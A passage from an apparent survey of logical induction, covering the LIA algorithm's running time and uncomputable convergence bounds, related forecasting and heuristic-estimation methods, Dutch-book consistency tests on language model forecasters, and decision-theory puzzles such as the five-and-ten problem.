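The list pairs every program with every polynomial, so a program that never stops appears with a limit of n² steps, again with a limit of n³ steps, and so on. Each day LIA runs every trader it has reached so far until the trader stops or hits its limit, so LIA's running time eventually exceeds every polynomial, even before it considers any prices. Whoever builds LIA can delay this by placing traders with high limits far down the list.

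To compute how much a trader could lose, Budgeter goes through every combination of true and false for the sentences the trader has traded and discards those that the released theorems exclude. Ten sentences have 1,024 combinations, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. The formula it returns can be just as large, because it takes the minimum of a set of numbers, one for each remaining combination. TradingFirm then repeats the work for every whole-dollar budget up to C, an amount too large for the trader to have lost. An efficient trader can order 2ⁿ shares on day n, since that number has only n + 1 binary digits, so by day 100 TradingFirm may have more than 10³⁰ budgets to go through.

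MarketMaker's search can also take impractically long. Suppose the combined order on day n involves ten sentences, and each price has to be right to within about 2⁻ⁿ dollars to keep the traders' gain within the day's allowance. On day 10 there are about 1,000 candidate prices for each sentence, which makes about 10³⁰ possible lists of prices. A computer that checked a billion lists a second could take 30 trillion years. Each further day doubles the candidates for each price, which multiplies the number of lists by 1,024. The search may end much sooner if a suitable list comes early.

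These figures are only illustrations. Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's running time underspecified, because it depends heavily on the order of the traders and the order in which MarketMaker tries the fractions.

### Why no logical inductor runs in polynomial time

Much of this running time comes from brute force, which a more efficient program might avoid. But no logical inductor can compute all its prices in polynomial time. The proof uses the sentence Lₙ, which is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 50 cents.

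1. Suppose a program computes the price of Lₙ on day n in polynomial time. A trader can then run this program on day n before placing an order.
2. If the price is below 50 cents, Lₙ is true, and the trader buys one share. Otherwise Lₙ is false, and the trader sells one. Either way it will gain at least 50 cents.
3. The trader makes no further bet until the deductive process has settled this one. It only buys below 50 cents and only sells at 50 cents or more, so it never has more than 50 cents at risk.
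4. The deductive process eventually settles every Lₙ, so the trader can bet again and again. Its winnings grow without limit, and it exploits the market.

The continuity rule permits this trader, although it resembles the excluded one that buys below 50 cents and otherwise sells. The rule only restricts how an order may depend on prices that the market supplies. This trader's program computes the price itself and outputs a fixed order to buy or sell one share, which is a constant and therefore continuous function of the market's prices.

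The argument fits a remark by Garrabrant and colleagues that anyone with enough computing power could tell whether the price of Lₙ is above or below 50 cents. Efficient traders would have that power if the price took only polynomial time to compute.

This trader fails because LIA uses more computing time than the trader is allowed. To compute LIA's prices for day n, the trader would have to simulate everything LIA does that day, including running the trader itself up to its time limit. It cannot finish within that limit, so it places no orders.

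A trader can run the price program with a time limit of, say, n⁵ steps and bet only on the days when the program finishes. If there were infinitely many such days, the trader would exploit the market. So for any polynomial, a logical inductor takes longer than that polynomial allows to compute the price of Lₙ on all but finitely many days. The argument does not exclude running times that grow only slightly faster than every polynomial, but LIA is much slower than that.

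This argument doesn't rule out a polynomial-time market that only has to withstand a narrower class of traders, such as those that run in linear time. But its prices would still have to take too long to compute for those traders to predict them.

### No program can say how long to wait

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, whichever logical inductor we use, no program can compute, for every theorem and every price below $1 (such as 95 or 99 cents), a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level.

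If a program could, we could use it to find out whether any given sentence A is a theorem. We would run two searches side by side:

- The first looks for a proof of A.
- The second looks for a broken promise, such as a price of 95 cents or less after the day from which a theorem would have to stay above 95 cents. It checks the corresponding promises for 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on as well.

If A is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If A is not a theorem, its limit price is below $1 by non-dogmatism. If that limit is 93 cents, for example, the price eventually stays below 95 cents, so the second search finds a broken promise. One of the two searches therefore always ends with the right answer. But Church and Turing showed that no program can sort all sentences into theorems and non-theorems.

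A bound for all sentences, not just theorems, would also make the limit prices computable, since we could wait the stated number of days and read off the price. That would contradict the result that no program can compute coherent probabilities over PA. The proof by two searches rules out a bound even for theorems alone, whose limit price we know in advance to be $1.

Every theorem still has a definite day after which its probability stays above 95 percent, but there is no general method for finding that day. A faster computer doesn't solve this problem, because it shortens each day but the number of days to wait is still unknown.

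### Ruined prices on finitely many days

The criterion does not limit the wait either. If we change a logical inductor's prices in any way on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *closure under finite perturbations*.

To see why, suppose the last change is on day 1,000 and a trader exploits the changed market. A second trader does nothing until day 1,001 and then places the same orders as the first. Some of the first trader's formulas may refer to prices from the first 1,000 days. If those price lists are finite, as LIA's are, the second trader's program can store the changed prices and use them in the formulas. The two traders' worths differ only by the limited amount the first trader gained or lost in its first 1,000 days. So the second trader exploits the original market, which is impossible if that market is a logical inductor.

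We could therefore replace LIA's first 10¹⁰⁰ price lists with a price of zero for every sentence. The new market would still meet the criterion, so every theorem about logical inductors would hold for it, yet nobody would ever see a useful price. This means that proving the prices are good by a given day requires facts about the particular algorithm, not just the criterion.

A market that published the limit prices P∞ every day from the start could fail the logical induction criterion, even if we ignore that no program could do this. Suppose the language contains symbols for bits about which the theory has no axioms. Every string of bits then has two one-bit continuations, and the cheaper one costs at most half as much as the string. By always choosing the cheaper continuation, we get a 10-bit string that costs at most 2⁻¹⁰ dollars, extend it to a 20-bit string that costs at most 2⁻²⁰ dollars,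 and so on. A trader who spends 50 cents on the first string, 25 cents on the second and half as much each time after that risks only a dollar, but its possible winnings have no limit because all the strings can be true together. The continuity rule does not protect this market because its prices never move, so the trader can compare them more and more finely and correct earlier purchases at no cost.

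Some readers find this troubling, since the market in question already has the prices that the logical inductor reaches only in the limit. One reply is that a logical inductor still learns to trust its later prices more than its present ones, so it moves towards what it regards as better beliefs. Another is that no computable reasoner could publish the limit prices anyway. The result does show that the criterion tests how prices respond to traders along the way, so accurate prices in the limit are not enough to satisfy it.

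### A limit on the number of mistakes

LIA's weights do provide one explicit bound. The proof that no trader exploits LIA shows that the copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars can never be worth more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

Consider a trader who waits until the deductive process has released a certain theorem, then buys a share of it on every day when the price is below 90 cents. It cannot lose money, so a budget of $1 is enough, and it gains more than 10 cents each time. (To keep its orders continuous, it also buys fractions of a share between 90 and 95 cents, which only adds to its winnings.)

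| Place on LIA's list | Most it can win | Days on which the price can be below 90 cents, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 120 |
| 2 | $24 | 240 |
| 10 | $6,144 | 61,440 |
| 20 | about $6.3 million | about 63 million |

The count starts once the trader is active and has confirmed the proof. Whoever builds LIA can choose which trader comes first, but each place further down the list doubles the limit.

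This bounds how many mistakes LIA makes, but not when it makes them. LIA could underprice the theorem on 119 days soon after the proof and once more a trillion years later. The bound is consistent with the uncomputable waiting times, because we can know that at most 120 mistakes will occur without knowing whether the last one has already happened.

The bound is even less informative for theorems that are still unproved. The trader behind provability induction buys one cheap share in a theorem and waits for the theorem to be proved before buying another. If it were first on the list and gained 20 cents each time, it could complete at most 60 rounds. But the prices may be wrong throughout each wait, and the wait can be long if the proof is long.

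### More computing each day, fewer days

Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between running time and learning speed. A logical inductor that spends longer computing each day's prices should need fewer days for its prices to approach their limits. They leave open how many fewer days it would need for a given increase in computing time.

One way to reduce the number of days a logical inductor needs is to skip most of them. The Alignment Forum post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* starts with an ordinary logical inductor and keeps only the prices from days 2^(2ⁿ) (4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion and so on). It sketches a proof that even traders who take exponential time cannot exploit the resulting market, if the deductive process skips the same days. On day n of the new market, such a trader might need 2^(n³) steps. From n = 10 on,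 this is less than 2^(2ⁿ), the number of the corresponding day in the original market. A trader who makes the same bets on those days in the original market, and does nothing in between, therefore runs in polynomial time. If the first trader exploited the new market, the second would exploit the original one, which no polynomial-time trader can do.

The new market's fifth list is the same as the original's list for day 4.3 billion. But if the original is LIA, computing that list means computing all 4.3 billion of the original's lists, so the new market takes fewer days to reach it but just as many steps.

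The same trick fails in reverse. Repeating each of LIA's lists for enough days would create a new market in which computing the next list takes only polynomial time in the day number. But the trader who computes the price of Lₙ in advance, with Lₙ now referring to the new market, would exploit it.

Logical inductors of different speeds can also disagree about sentences that both will eventually settle. Suppose an ordinary logical inductor's price for Lₙ approaches 50 cents. A slower one, built to withstand traders with enough time to compute the first one's prices, learns to price each Lₙ correctly, near $1 or near $0. Both meet the criterion, but a market that publishes the average of their prices does not. Its price for Lₙ approaches 75 cents when Lₙ is true and 25 cents when it is false, so a trader can buy when the price is near 75 cents and sell when it is near 25 cents, gaining about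 25 cents each time.

Unlimited computing time would not make early prices reliable. Even if we admitted a trader who could consult an oracle about which sentences are theorems, the criterion would only prevent this trader from winning without limit, so the prices could still be wrong for any finite number of days.

### A version that runs

Programmers can run the construction on a very small scale. Monastic Academy's package *Logical induction in Python* follows the 2016 algorithm and favors simplicity over efficiency. At each update, the user supplies a trading algorithm and a sentence to treat as true from then on. The program returns a price for each of a finite number of sentences.

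The example that comes with it makes two updates, with sentences about the colour of the sky. Part of its output is:

| Sentence | Price after update 1 | Price after update 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue | $1 | $0 |
| The sky is blue or the sky is green | $0 | $1 |

The first list is incoherent because the first sentence implies the second. The criterion allows such prices on the first day, when only one trading algorithm has entered the market, so they don't indicate a fault in the program.

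The package leaves out the list of all efficient traders. Instead, the user supplies traders one at a time, and the program can only guard against those. It can show how budgets and prices work for a few sentences, but not whether LIA would learn anything about digits of pi or long-running programs in a reasonable time. That depends on traders the user would first have to think of, and on searches that grow exponentially with the number of sentences.

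### Whether the guarantees are empty

A sceptic could say that LIA's guarantees are useless to anyone with a deadline, because they don't specify when its probabilities will become accurate. In the game between programs from *Math for AI safety*, a program that hasn't yet found a proof could use the probability LIA assigns to "the opponent cooperates" as a guide. But computing that probability could take far longer than the proof search, and the theorems don't guarantee that it would be accurate on that particular day.

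One can defend logical induction as Aaronson defends polynomial time, by arguing that such guarantees have served well in practice, but this argument relies on long experience of running algorithms. Nobody has that experience with LIA, and two updates about the colour of the sky are too few to provide it. The bound on LIA's mistakes is a better answer to the objection that the guarantees are empty, because it holds from the first day. However, it is useful only for traders near the top of the list, and one still has to compute the prices.

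Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds", and they do not claim that their algorithm is practical. They hope that a much smaller version might still work well. It would cover a limited subject, use a collection of very fast traders, and look for approximately stable prices with a standard method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. In 2016 they wrote that nobody had yet done this experiment.

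Adjusting the prices in small steps could avoid much of the search for stable prices. In the earlier example, adding the trader's whole order made the prices of A and B cycle, but adding half of it each time brings them steadily closer to the stable price of 50 cents each. This method fails for a trader who orders b − 0.5 shares of A and 0.5 − a shares of B when their prices are a and b. The stable prices are again 50 cents, but adding any fixed fraction of the order moves the prices further away from them.

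## Methods with efficient algorithms or finite-time guarantees

LIA comes with no figure for how long one must wait for good probabilities. Such figures are routine in the theory of combining forecasters. Suppose N forecasters each give a probability for every one of T yes-or-no questions, and each forecast loses points equal to the square of its error, so that a loss lies between 0 and 1. A simple program can combine the forecasts so that its average loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most

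√(ln N / (2T)).

With 1,000 forecasters and 10,000 questions, this is √(6.91 / 20,000), or about 0.019. If the best forecaster loses an average of 0.15 points per question, the program loses at most 0.169 per question. This bound holds whatever the answers turn out to be, and nobody has to know in advance which forecaster will do best.

### How the program combines them

The program starts every forecaster at a weight of 1 and outputs the weighted average of their forecasts. After each answer, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η = √(8 ln N / T). In the example η is about 0.074, so a forecaster that was completely wrong loses about 7% of its weight.

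Let L be the program's total loss and B the best forecaster's. The bound follows from the total weight at the end:

1. It is at least e^(−ηB), which is the weight of the best forecaster alone.
2. It is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). When the program loses points, its forecasters lose at least as many on average, so their weights shrink.
3. Therefore L − B ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8. With the chosen η, the right side is √(T ln N / 2), and dividing by T gives the bound on the average.

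Adding forecasters reduces the guaranteed accuracy only slightly. A million of them would raise the bound from 0.019 to 0.026, but the program would have a thousand times as many weights to update.

The method relies on a finite list of forecasters, prompt answers and a fixed list of questions, and logical induction assumes none of these. If an infinite list of traders were the only difference, unequal starting weights like those in Beygelzimer's markets could handle it. Slow answers are a bigger problem. If every answer arrives 99 questions late, one can run 100 copies of the program, each on every hundredth question, but the bound rises to 0.19. That is nearly useless, because a forecaster who always says 50% loses only 0.25. If the delays grow without limit, as they can with proofs, no bound of this kind remains. The bound also covers only the average over one list, whereas a logical inductor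 has to assign a probability to every sentence, and those probabilities have to hold up under every efficient way of selecting sentences.

### Betting on a number plate

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) uses an efficient program but covers only some of the questions. In its opening example, a car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend bets at ten to one that the number is composite. Few people could test this in their heads. But about one in 16 numbers of that size is prime, and ruling out the factors 2, 3 and 5 raises the chance to just under a quarter (1/16 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4). The bet is well worth taking at those odds, even though the friend wins, since 7614829 is 271 × 28,099.

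The estimate is a good one because the same method does well on number plates in general. Kosoy therefore starts with a supply of random questions of each size k, such as "does the smallest prime factor of this k-digit number end in a 7?" (Primality itself would be too easy, since a known method settles it in polynomial time.) An estimator P answers each question with a number, in time polynomial in k. It is *optimal* if every other polynomial-time program Q satisfies

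average of (P − truth)² ≤ average of (Q − truth)² + ε(k).

Here the truth is 1 or 0, the averages are over the random questions of size k, and ε(k) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k. Kosoy also studies versions whose error shrinks more slowly.

A logical inductor has to be slower than its traders because it must price sentences such as Lₙ, which are about its own prices. Kosoy fixes the questions before the estimator is chosen, so no question can depend on the estimator's answer.

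Optimal estimators behave much like probabilities. Under some technical assumptions, about 30% of the questions given an estimate near 30% have the answer yes, if such questions are not too rare. Estimates for mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the estimate that one of them holds. The average difference between two optimal estimators for the same questions shrinks to zero, while two logical inductors can disagree forever about an independent sentence. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptography assumes, one can construct questions with definite answers for which a constant estimate of 50% is optimal.

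Proving that a particular estimator is optimal requires showing that no efficient program does better, which is usually very hard. Kosoy instead proves two general existence theorems, with a weaker error term. The more general one allows an *advice string*, a short text that depends only on the size of the question. The string contains the best program of the permitted length. Someone has to find that program beforehand, which may take a lot of computation or even be impossible.

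The other theorem covers problems for which a program can efficiently generate random questions together with their answers. For example, a program can choose two primes and multiply them to produce a number with known factors. The estimator generates many such examples, tries every program up to a certain length on them for a limited time, and uses the program with the smallest squared error. For lengths up to 20 bits, it runs about 2 million programs on 20⁴ = 160,000 examples each, which is more than 300 billion runs. For lengths up to 100 bits there are over 10³⁰ programs, so nobody could use this estimator to find a program of ordinary length. The running time is polynomial only because the permitted length grows logarithmically.

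Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose there is a single question of each size, such as whether digit number Ack(k,k) of pi is a 7. At every size, either the estimator that always answers 0 or the one that always answers 1 is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do about as well as both, so it would have to be almost exactly right at every large size, which is impossible if no efficient program can predict the digits. A logical inductor can still settle on a probability of 10% for the same claims, because a trader has to profit over the whole sequence to exploit it.

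Kosoy also deliberately leaves out many individual conjectures. Kosoy argues that it is unclear whether "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, since nobody knows how long a bet on it would stay open. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors.) Logical induction does assign probabilities to such sentences, but to do so it relies on shares that may never pay out.

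### Models that describe only part of the world

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses the market again, but for a stream of observations instead of mathematical sentences. An *incomplete model* specifies one feature of the source and allows every probability distribution that has this feature. For example, a model may allow every distribution in which every second bit repeats the one before it, however the other bits arise. Another, for a noisy sensor with three possible readings, may allow every distribution in which each reading always has a probability of at least 10%.

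The main theorem is that for any list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the source satisfies. In the example with repeated bits, the probability the forecaster gives to a match approaches 100%, both for the next pair and for the pair 50 places further on. This holds even if the other bits depend on the forecasts. The usual bounds for combining forecasters also hold for arbitrary sequences, but Kosoy notes that they generally cover only short-term forecasts.

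The proof adapts the construction behind LIA. Each model is assigned gamblers whose bets are favourable if the model is true. Suppose a model requires the probability of a 1 to be at least 60%, and the forecast is 50%. A gambler who buys a share for 50 cents then expects to gain at least 10 cents under every distribution the model allows. In general, the allowed distributions form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set. By a theorem of geometry, a favourable bet exists whenever the forecast lies outside this set. The forecasts, like LIA's prices, come from a fixed-point theorem.

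This result is no closer to a usable program than LIA, because the theorem gives no rate of convergence and Kosoy does not analyse the computing time. Kusum's predictor has an explicit bound for rules of this kind, but it needs a reflective oracle.

### Estimating the number of twin primes

Number theorists often estimate what they cannot prove by assuming that facts with no known connection are independent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with the number of twin prime pairs below N. About one in ln N of the numbers below N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold for about one number in (ln N)², which gives N/(ln N)² pairs, or about 5,240 for N = 1,000,000.

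The two facts are not quite independent, which calls for corrections:

- If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime.
- The chance that 3 divides neither x nor x + 2 is 1/3, while independence would give (2/3)² = 4/9. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4.
- The corresponding factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes are closer and closer to 1.

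Together these factors come to about 1.32 and raise the estimate to about 6,920. Primes are also denser among smaller numbers, so using the density at each x instead of at N raises the estimate further to about 8,250, compared with the true count of 8,169.

The expected number of pairs grows without limit as N grows, so the same reasoning gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1. This does not make the conjecture certain, because the probabilities account for chance but not for a connection between the numbers that everyone has overlooked. For example, the first calculation also gives N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by one, and infinitely many such pairs with probability 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

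Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center want to make this reasoning exact. A *heuristic estimator* would be a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess, much as a proof checker takes a statement and a proof and reports whether the proof is valid. They list six conditions. The estimator should get constants right, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. It should respect proofs. Irrelevant arguments should not affect it, and neither should repeating or reordering the relevant ones. It should estimate a product by multiplying its estimates of the factors unless some argument connects them. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions.

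Treating a circuit's gates as independent can give a poor estimate even when the circuit is small. In one example with three random input bits, this method gives a 47% chance that the output is 1. The true chance is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input. An estimator that tracks chosen correlations can be more accurate, but the version in the paper often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. With three bits, one could try all eight inputs instead, but a good estimator would be valuable for very rare outputs, since it takes about 2²⁵⁶ random trials to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹².

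Christiano and colleagues observe that a logical inductor would learn to trust arguments like the one about twin primes only after seeing them predict well, much as Hardy came to trust Ramanujan. A heuristic estimator should respond to the argument itself, but this lets whoever supplies the arguments mislead it by choosing which proofs to show. For example, suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and only A is 1, so their sum is −1. The estimator's initial estimate of the sum is 0, and a valid proof that A is 1 moves it to 1, further from the truth.

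*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, an estimator might be asked for the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any digit is known, it should estimate 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 should change the estimate to 90.5, and proofs of all twenty digits should bring it to the correct sum, 78. Before the estimator sees these proofs, its expected value for the later estimate should also be 90. Logical inductors have a similar property in the limit, called no expected net update.

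An estimator could meet this condition by a trick, such as treating every question about its own output as a special case. The paper therefore also considers whether an estimator's errors average out to zero over a known range of problems, even when weighted by some simple predictor. For one such problem, the expected product of correlated normal variables, computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which has no known efficient method. Approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions about the predictors. In 2024 the paper still called a heuristic estimator a hypothetical algorithm.

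### Dutch books against language models

One can also calculate how much a bookmaker could win by betting against an existing forecaster. Several groups have done this with language models, which people now use to forecast elections and share prices. The test doesn't require knowing the answers, so it works even for questions that will stay open for years.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put logically related questions to models in separate queries and checked the answers against ten rules. One rule is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Another is that the probability of "P and Q" equals that of P times that of Q given P. The score is the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker who uses the model's probabilities as prices. If a statement costs p and its negation costs q, this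 profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Prices of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.010, the threshold for a violation. Prices of 89% and 1% also sum to ten points away from 100%, but they give a profit of 0.057 because the formula weights errors more heavily near 0 and 1.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, violated the negation rule in 58% of cases on questions from forecasting websites and in 52% on questions from news articles. Models with fewer violations tended to forecast better, but this depended on the rule. For the rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between violations and squared forecasting error was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation rule, it was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models may be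 better at both following the rules and forecasting.

Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a forecaster who always says 50% never breaks the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. Paleka and colleagues built a program that replaces a model's forecasts with the consistent ones a trader would bet on. This reduced violations of the rules it corrected for, but did not reliably reduce violations of other rules or improve accuracy.

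Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test a whole set of forecasts at once. They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall within certain ranges, and calculated the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar staked. One model gave two neighbouring ranges 40% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%. A bookmaker who buys the bets on the two parts and sells the bet on the whole, staking a third of a dollar on each, makes 1.1 cents whatever happens.

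The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least coherent. Squared forecasting errors varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked in largely the same order on both measures. For the most coherent model, adding questions about two stocks jointly raised the profit by 0.24 cents, and irrelevant details in the question could raise it tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar also stress that coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

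*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) concludes more favourably that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. The standards may differ, because a model can identify two events as mutually exclusive and still give them inconsistent probabilities when the questions come in separate conversations.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that models trained by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of their forecasts violate Paleka and colleagues' rules less. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model to reconcile forecasts. For each question, another model writes related ones, such as its negation or a stricter version. The forecaster, a version of GPT-5.1 that can search the news, answers them all. The small model then reads the forecaster's reasoning and revises the probabilities.

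On 1,587 test questions, this reduced the measures of inconsistency by 82–90% and the squared forecasting error by 9.3%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent ones removed all the inconsistency but reduced the error by only 2.8%. The small model reduced the error by 2.7% when it had no access to the reasoning. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from the reasoning rather than from consistency.

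These checks apply de Finetti's test to small groups of events whose logical relations someone has specified. Yuan and colleagues handle only three kinds of relation and cannot practically reconcile large numbers of forecasts together. Andrews and Sarkar's calculation covers every combination of outcomes, of which there are 4 for one day of returns, 256 for four days and about a million for ten. It therefore has the same exponential growth as LIA's Budgeter. A logical inductor also has to learn how sentences are related before the deductive process has established it.

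None of these methods is a faster version of logical induction, and *Math for AI safety*, a September 2026 survey, still presents the theory in its original form. The table compares them with LIA.

| Method | Running time | Guarantee | Statements covered | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining N forecasters | About N steps per question | Explicit bound after T questions | One list of questions with prompt answers | Yes, routinely |
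| LIA | Eventually exceeds every polynomial | Mostly asymptotic | Every sentence of a formal language | Only with a few hand-written traders |
| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | Polynomial, in some cases with advice | Asymptotic, on average over random questions | Families of questions with definite answers | Not in the 2016 paper |
| Incomplete models | Not analysed | Asymptotic, with probability 1 | Streams of observations | Not in the 2017 paper |
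| Heuristic estimators | Efficient by definition | None yet, only desired properties | Any mathematical quantity, given arguments about it | Only simple versions that fail some of the conditions |
| Consistency checks | A few queries and a calculation per group of questions | Exact for the forecasts tested, none for others | Small groups of events with known relations | Yes, on many language models |

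## From probabilities to decisions

Someone betting on Savage's remote digit of pi must decide whether to compute it first, which may cost more than the bet is worth. In the passage Hacking quotes, Savage wonders whether a theory could allow for this cost, "or would that entail paradox". A logical inductor can learn to give each possible value of such a digit a probability of 10%. That doesn't settle whether to compute the digit, and using the inductor's probabilities to choose between actions leads to something close to paradox.

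### What is worth computing

Suppose a share that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 costs 8 cents. Someone who thinks a 7 has a probability of 10% expects to gain 2 cents by buying the share. Someone who computes the digit first will buy only if it is a 7, which gives a 10% chance of gaining 92 cents, or 9.2 cents on average. The computation is therefore worth 7.2 cents, and anyone whose computer time costs more than that should buy the share without computing the digit.

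Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied such choices between computations in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1971 distinguished perfect rationality from a second type of rationality that takes into account the resources that deliberation uses.

Garrabrant and colleagues include "decision rationality" among their seventeen desirable properties. A reasoner should be able to concentrate on the claims that matter for a decision, and use only as much computation on them as it takes for the right choice to become clear. LIA can't do this, because on day n it runs the first n traders on its list regardless of the question, and there is no obvious way to direct it towards Goldbach's conjecture. A separate program might ask a partly trained logical inductor which other statements bear on the conjecture, and sometimes train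 it further, but Garrabrant and colleagues call this idea purely speculative. Such a program would also have to know how much computation a task needs, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of this.

Deciding what to compute also takes computation, so Russell and his colleagues looked for the best program that a given machine can run. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) observe that this moves the decision from the agent to its designer, who will generally find it hard to make.

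### Supposing something false

An agent that compares two actions has to consider what would follow from each. If the agent is a deterministic program, it will take only one of them, and PA can refute the statement that it takes the other. The agent then needs a sensible answer to a *counterpossible* question, a question about what would follow from something logically impossible.

Mathematicians often answer questions about what would be true if a given statement were false. In 1993, before Fermat's last theorem was proved, they would have said that if it were false, some elliptic curves would lack a property called modularity. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, the formally correct answer has been that everything would follow, including 1 = 2, but the earlier answer is still better.

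If asked what else would hold if Fermat's theorem were false, a logical inductor would answer with a conditional price. Until the theorem is proved, it is false in some plausible worlds, and the prices may well reflect what else would hold in those worlds. But closure under conditioning guarantees nothing useful when the theory refutes the condition, and Garrabrant and colleagues found no other guarantee. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reviews two partial attempts to formalise this kind of reasoning for decisions and finds neither fully satisfactory.

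### Five dollars or ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and tries to get as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program, which spends some time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

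If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, although one would expect it to take the $10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. So is the second half, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can verify this argument, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves P.
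4. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking the $10 would bring nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the $10. A different agent could find the shortest proof about both actions and choose whichever action is better according to that proof. That agent takes the $10 here, but in a world that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may again be spurious.

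Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain of its choice has to divide zero by zero when it conditions on the alternative. If it is slightly uncertain, the division is possible, but the answer may still not be sensible. Suppose an agent always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It would expect turning right to go badly because a damaged agent does many foolish things, but this is a poor reason for turning left.

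### The same mistake at market prices

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between $5 and $10 each day. The agent estimates its payoff conditional on each action, and takes the $5 if the estimate for that action is higher and the $10 otherwise. For some logical inductors, the agent ends up taking the $5 every day.

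Suppose these are the prices on one such day:

| Sentence | Price | Worth once settled |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the $10 | 1 cent | 0 |
| The agent takes the $10 and gets $10 | 0.1 cents | 0 |

The conditional price of getting $10, given that the agent takes the $10 bill, is 0.1/1, or 10%. If it would otherwise get nothing, the agent expects $1 from taking the $10 bill and about $5 from taking the $5 bill. It takes the $5 bill, so both sentences turn out false, and both prices were nearly right.

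Affine provability induction applies, because "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" is a theorem, but it only requires the difference between the two prices to shrink to zero. The decision depends on their ratio, and both prices can approach zero while one stays ten times the other.

In Garrabrant's construction, one trader starts with most of the money and uses it to hold the conditional estimates at these misleading levels. Its bets about the $10 are void whenever the agent takes the $5, and its bets about the $5 are accurate, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. No other trader has enough money to move the estimates.

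This is a worst case, and other logical inductors may do better. In the comments on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat explains that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to work out precisely, so people study adversarial traders instead. He also suggests repairing this example by making each day's prices obey propositional logic and pricing every proved sentence at $1. The two sentences in the table would then have the same price once the theorem was proved. But the repair needs a proof of what each action brings, and a logical inductor would be most useful in cases that lack such a proof.

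### Forced exploration

A more general repair makes the agent occasionally try each action, by having it take any action whose price falls below a threshold, such as 1 cent. The price of a neglected action can't stay below 1 cent for long, for the same reason that the price of Lₙ can't stay below 50 cents. The agent takes that action about 1% of the time, at times its prices don't predict. Bets about the $10 now sometimes count, so the rich trader loses money and the agent learns to take the $10 almost every time.

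But an agent that makes a million decisions this way will act against its own judgment about 10,000 times, and one of those actions could be disastrous. The agent may also learn the wrong lesson from them. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpredicted and unpunished, but an applicant whose policy is to steal won't get the job.

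Garrabrant shows the same effect in an example where the agent receives, besides the bill, a bonus of $100 times the price of "the agent takes the $5".

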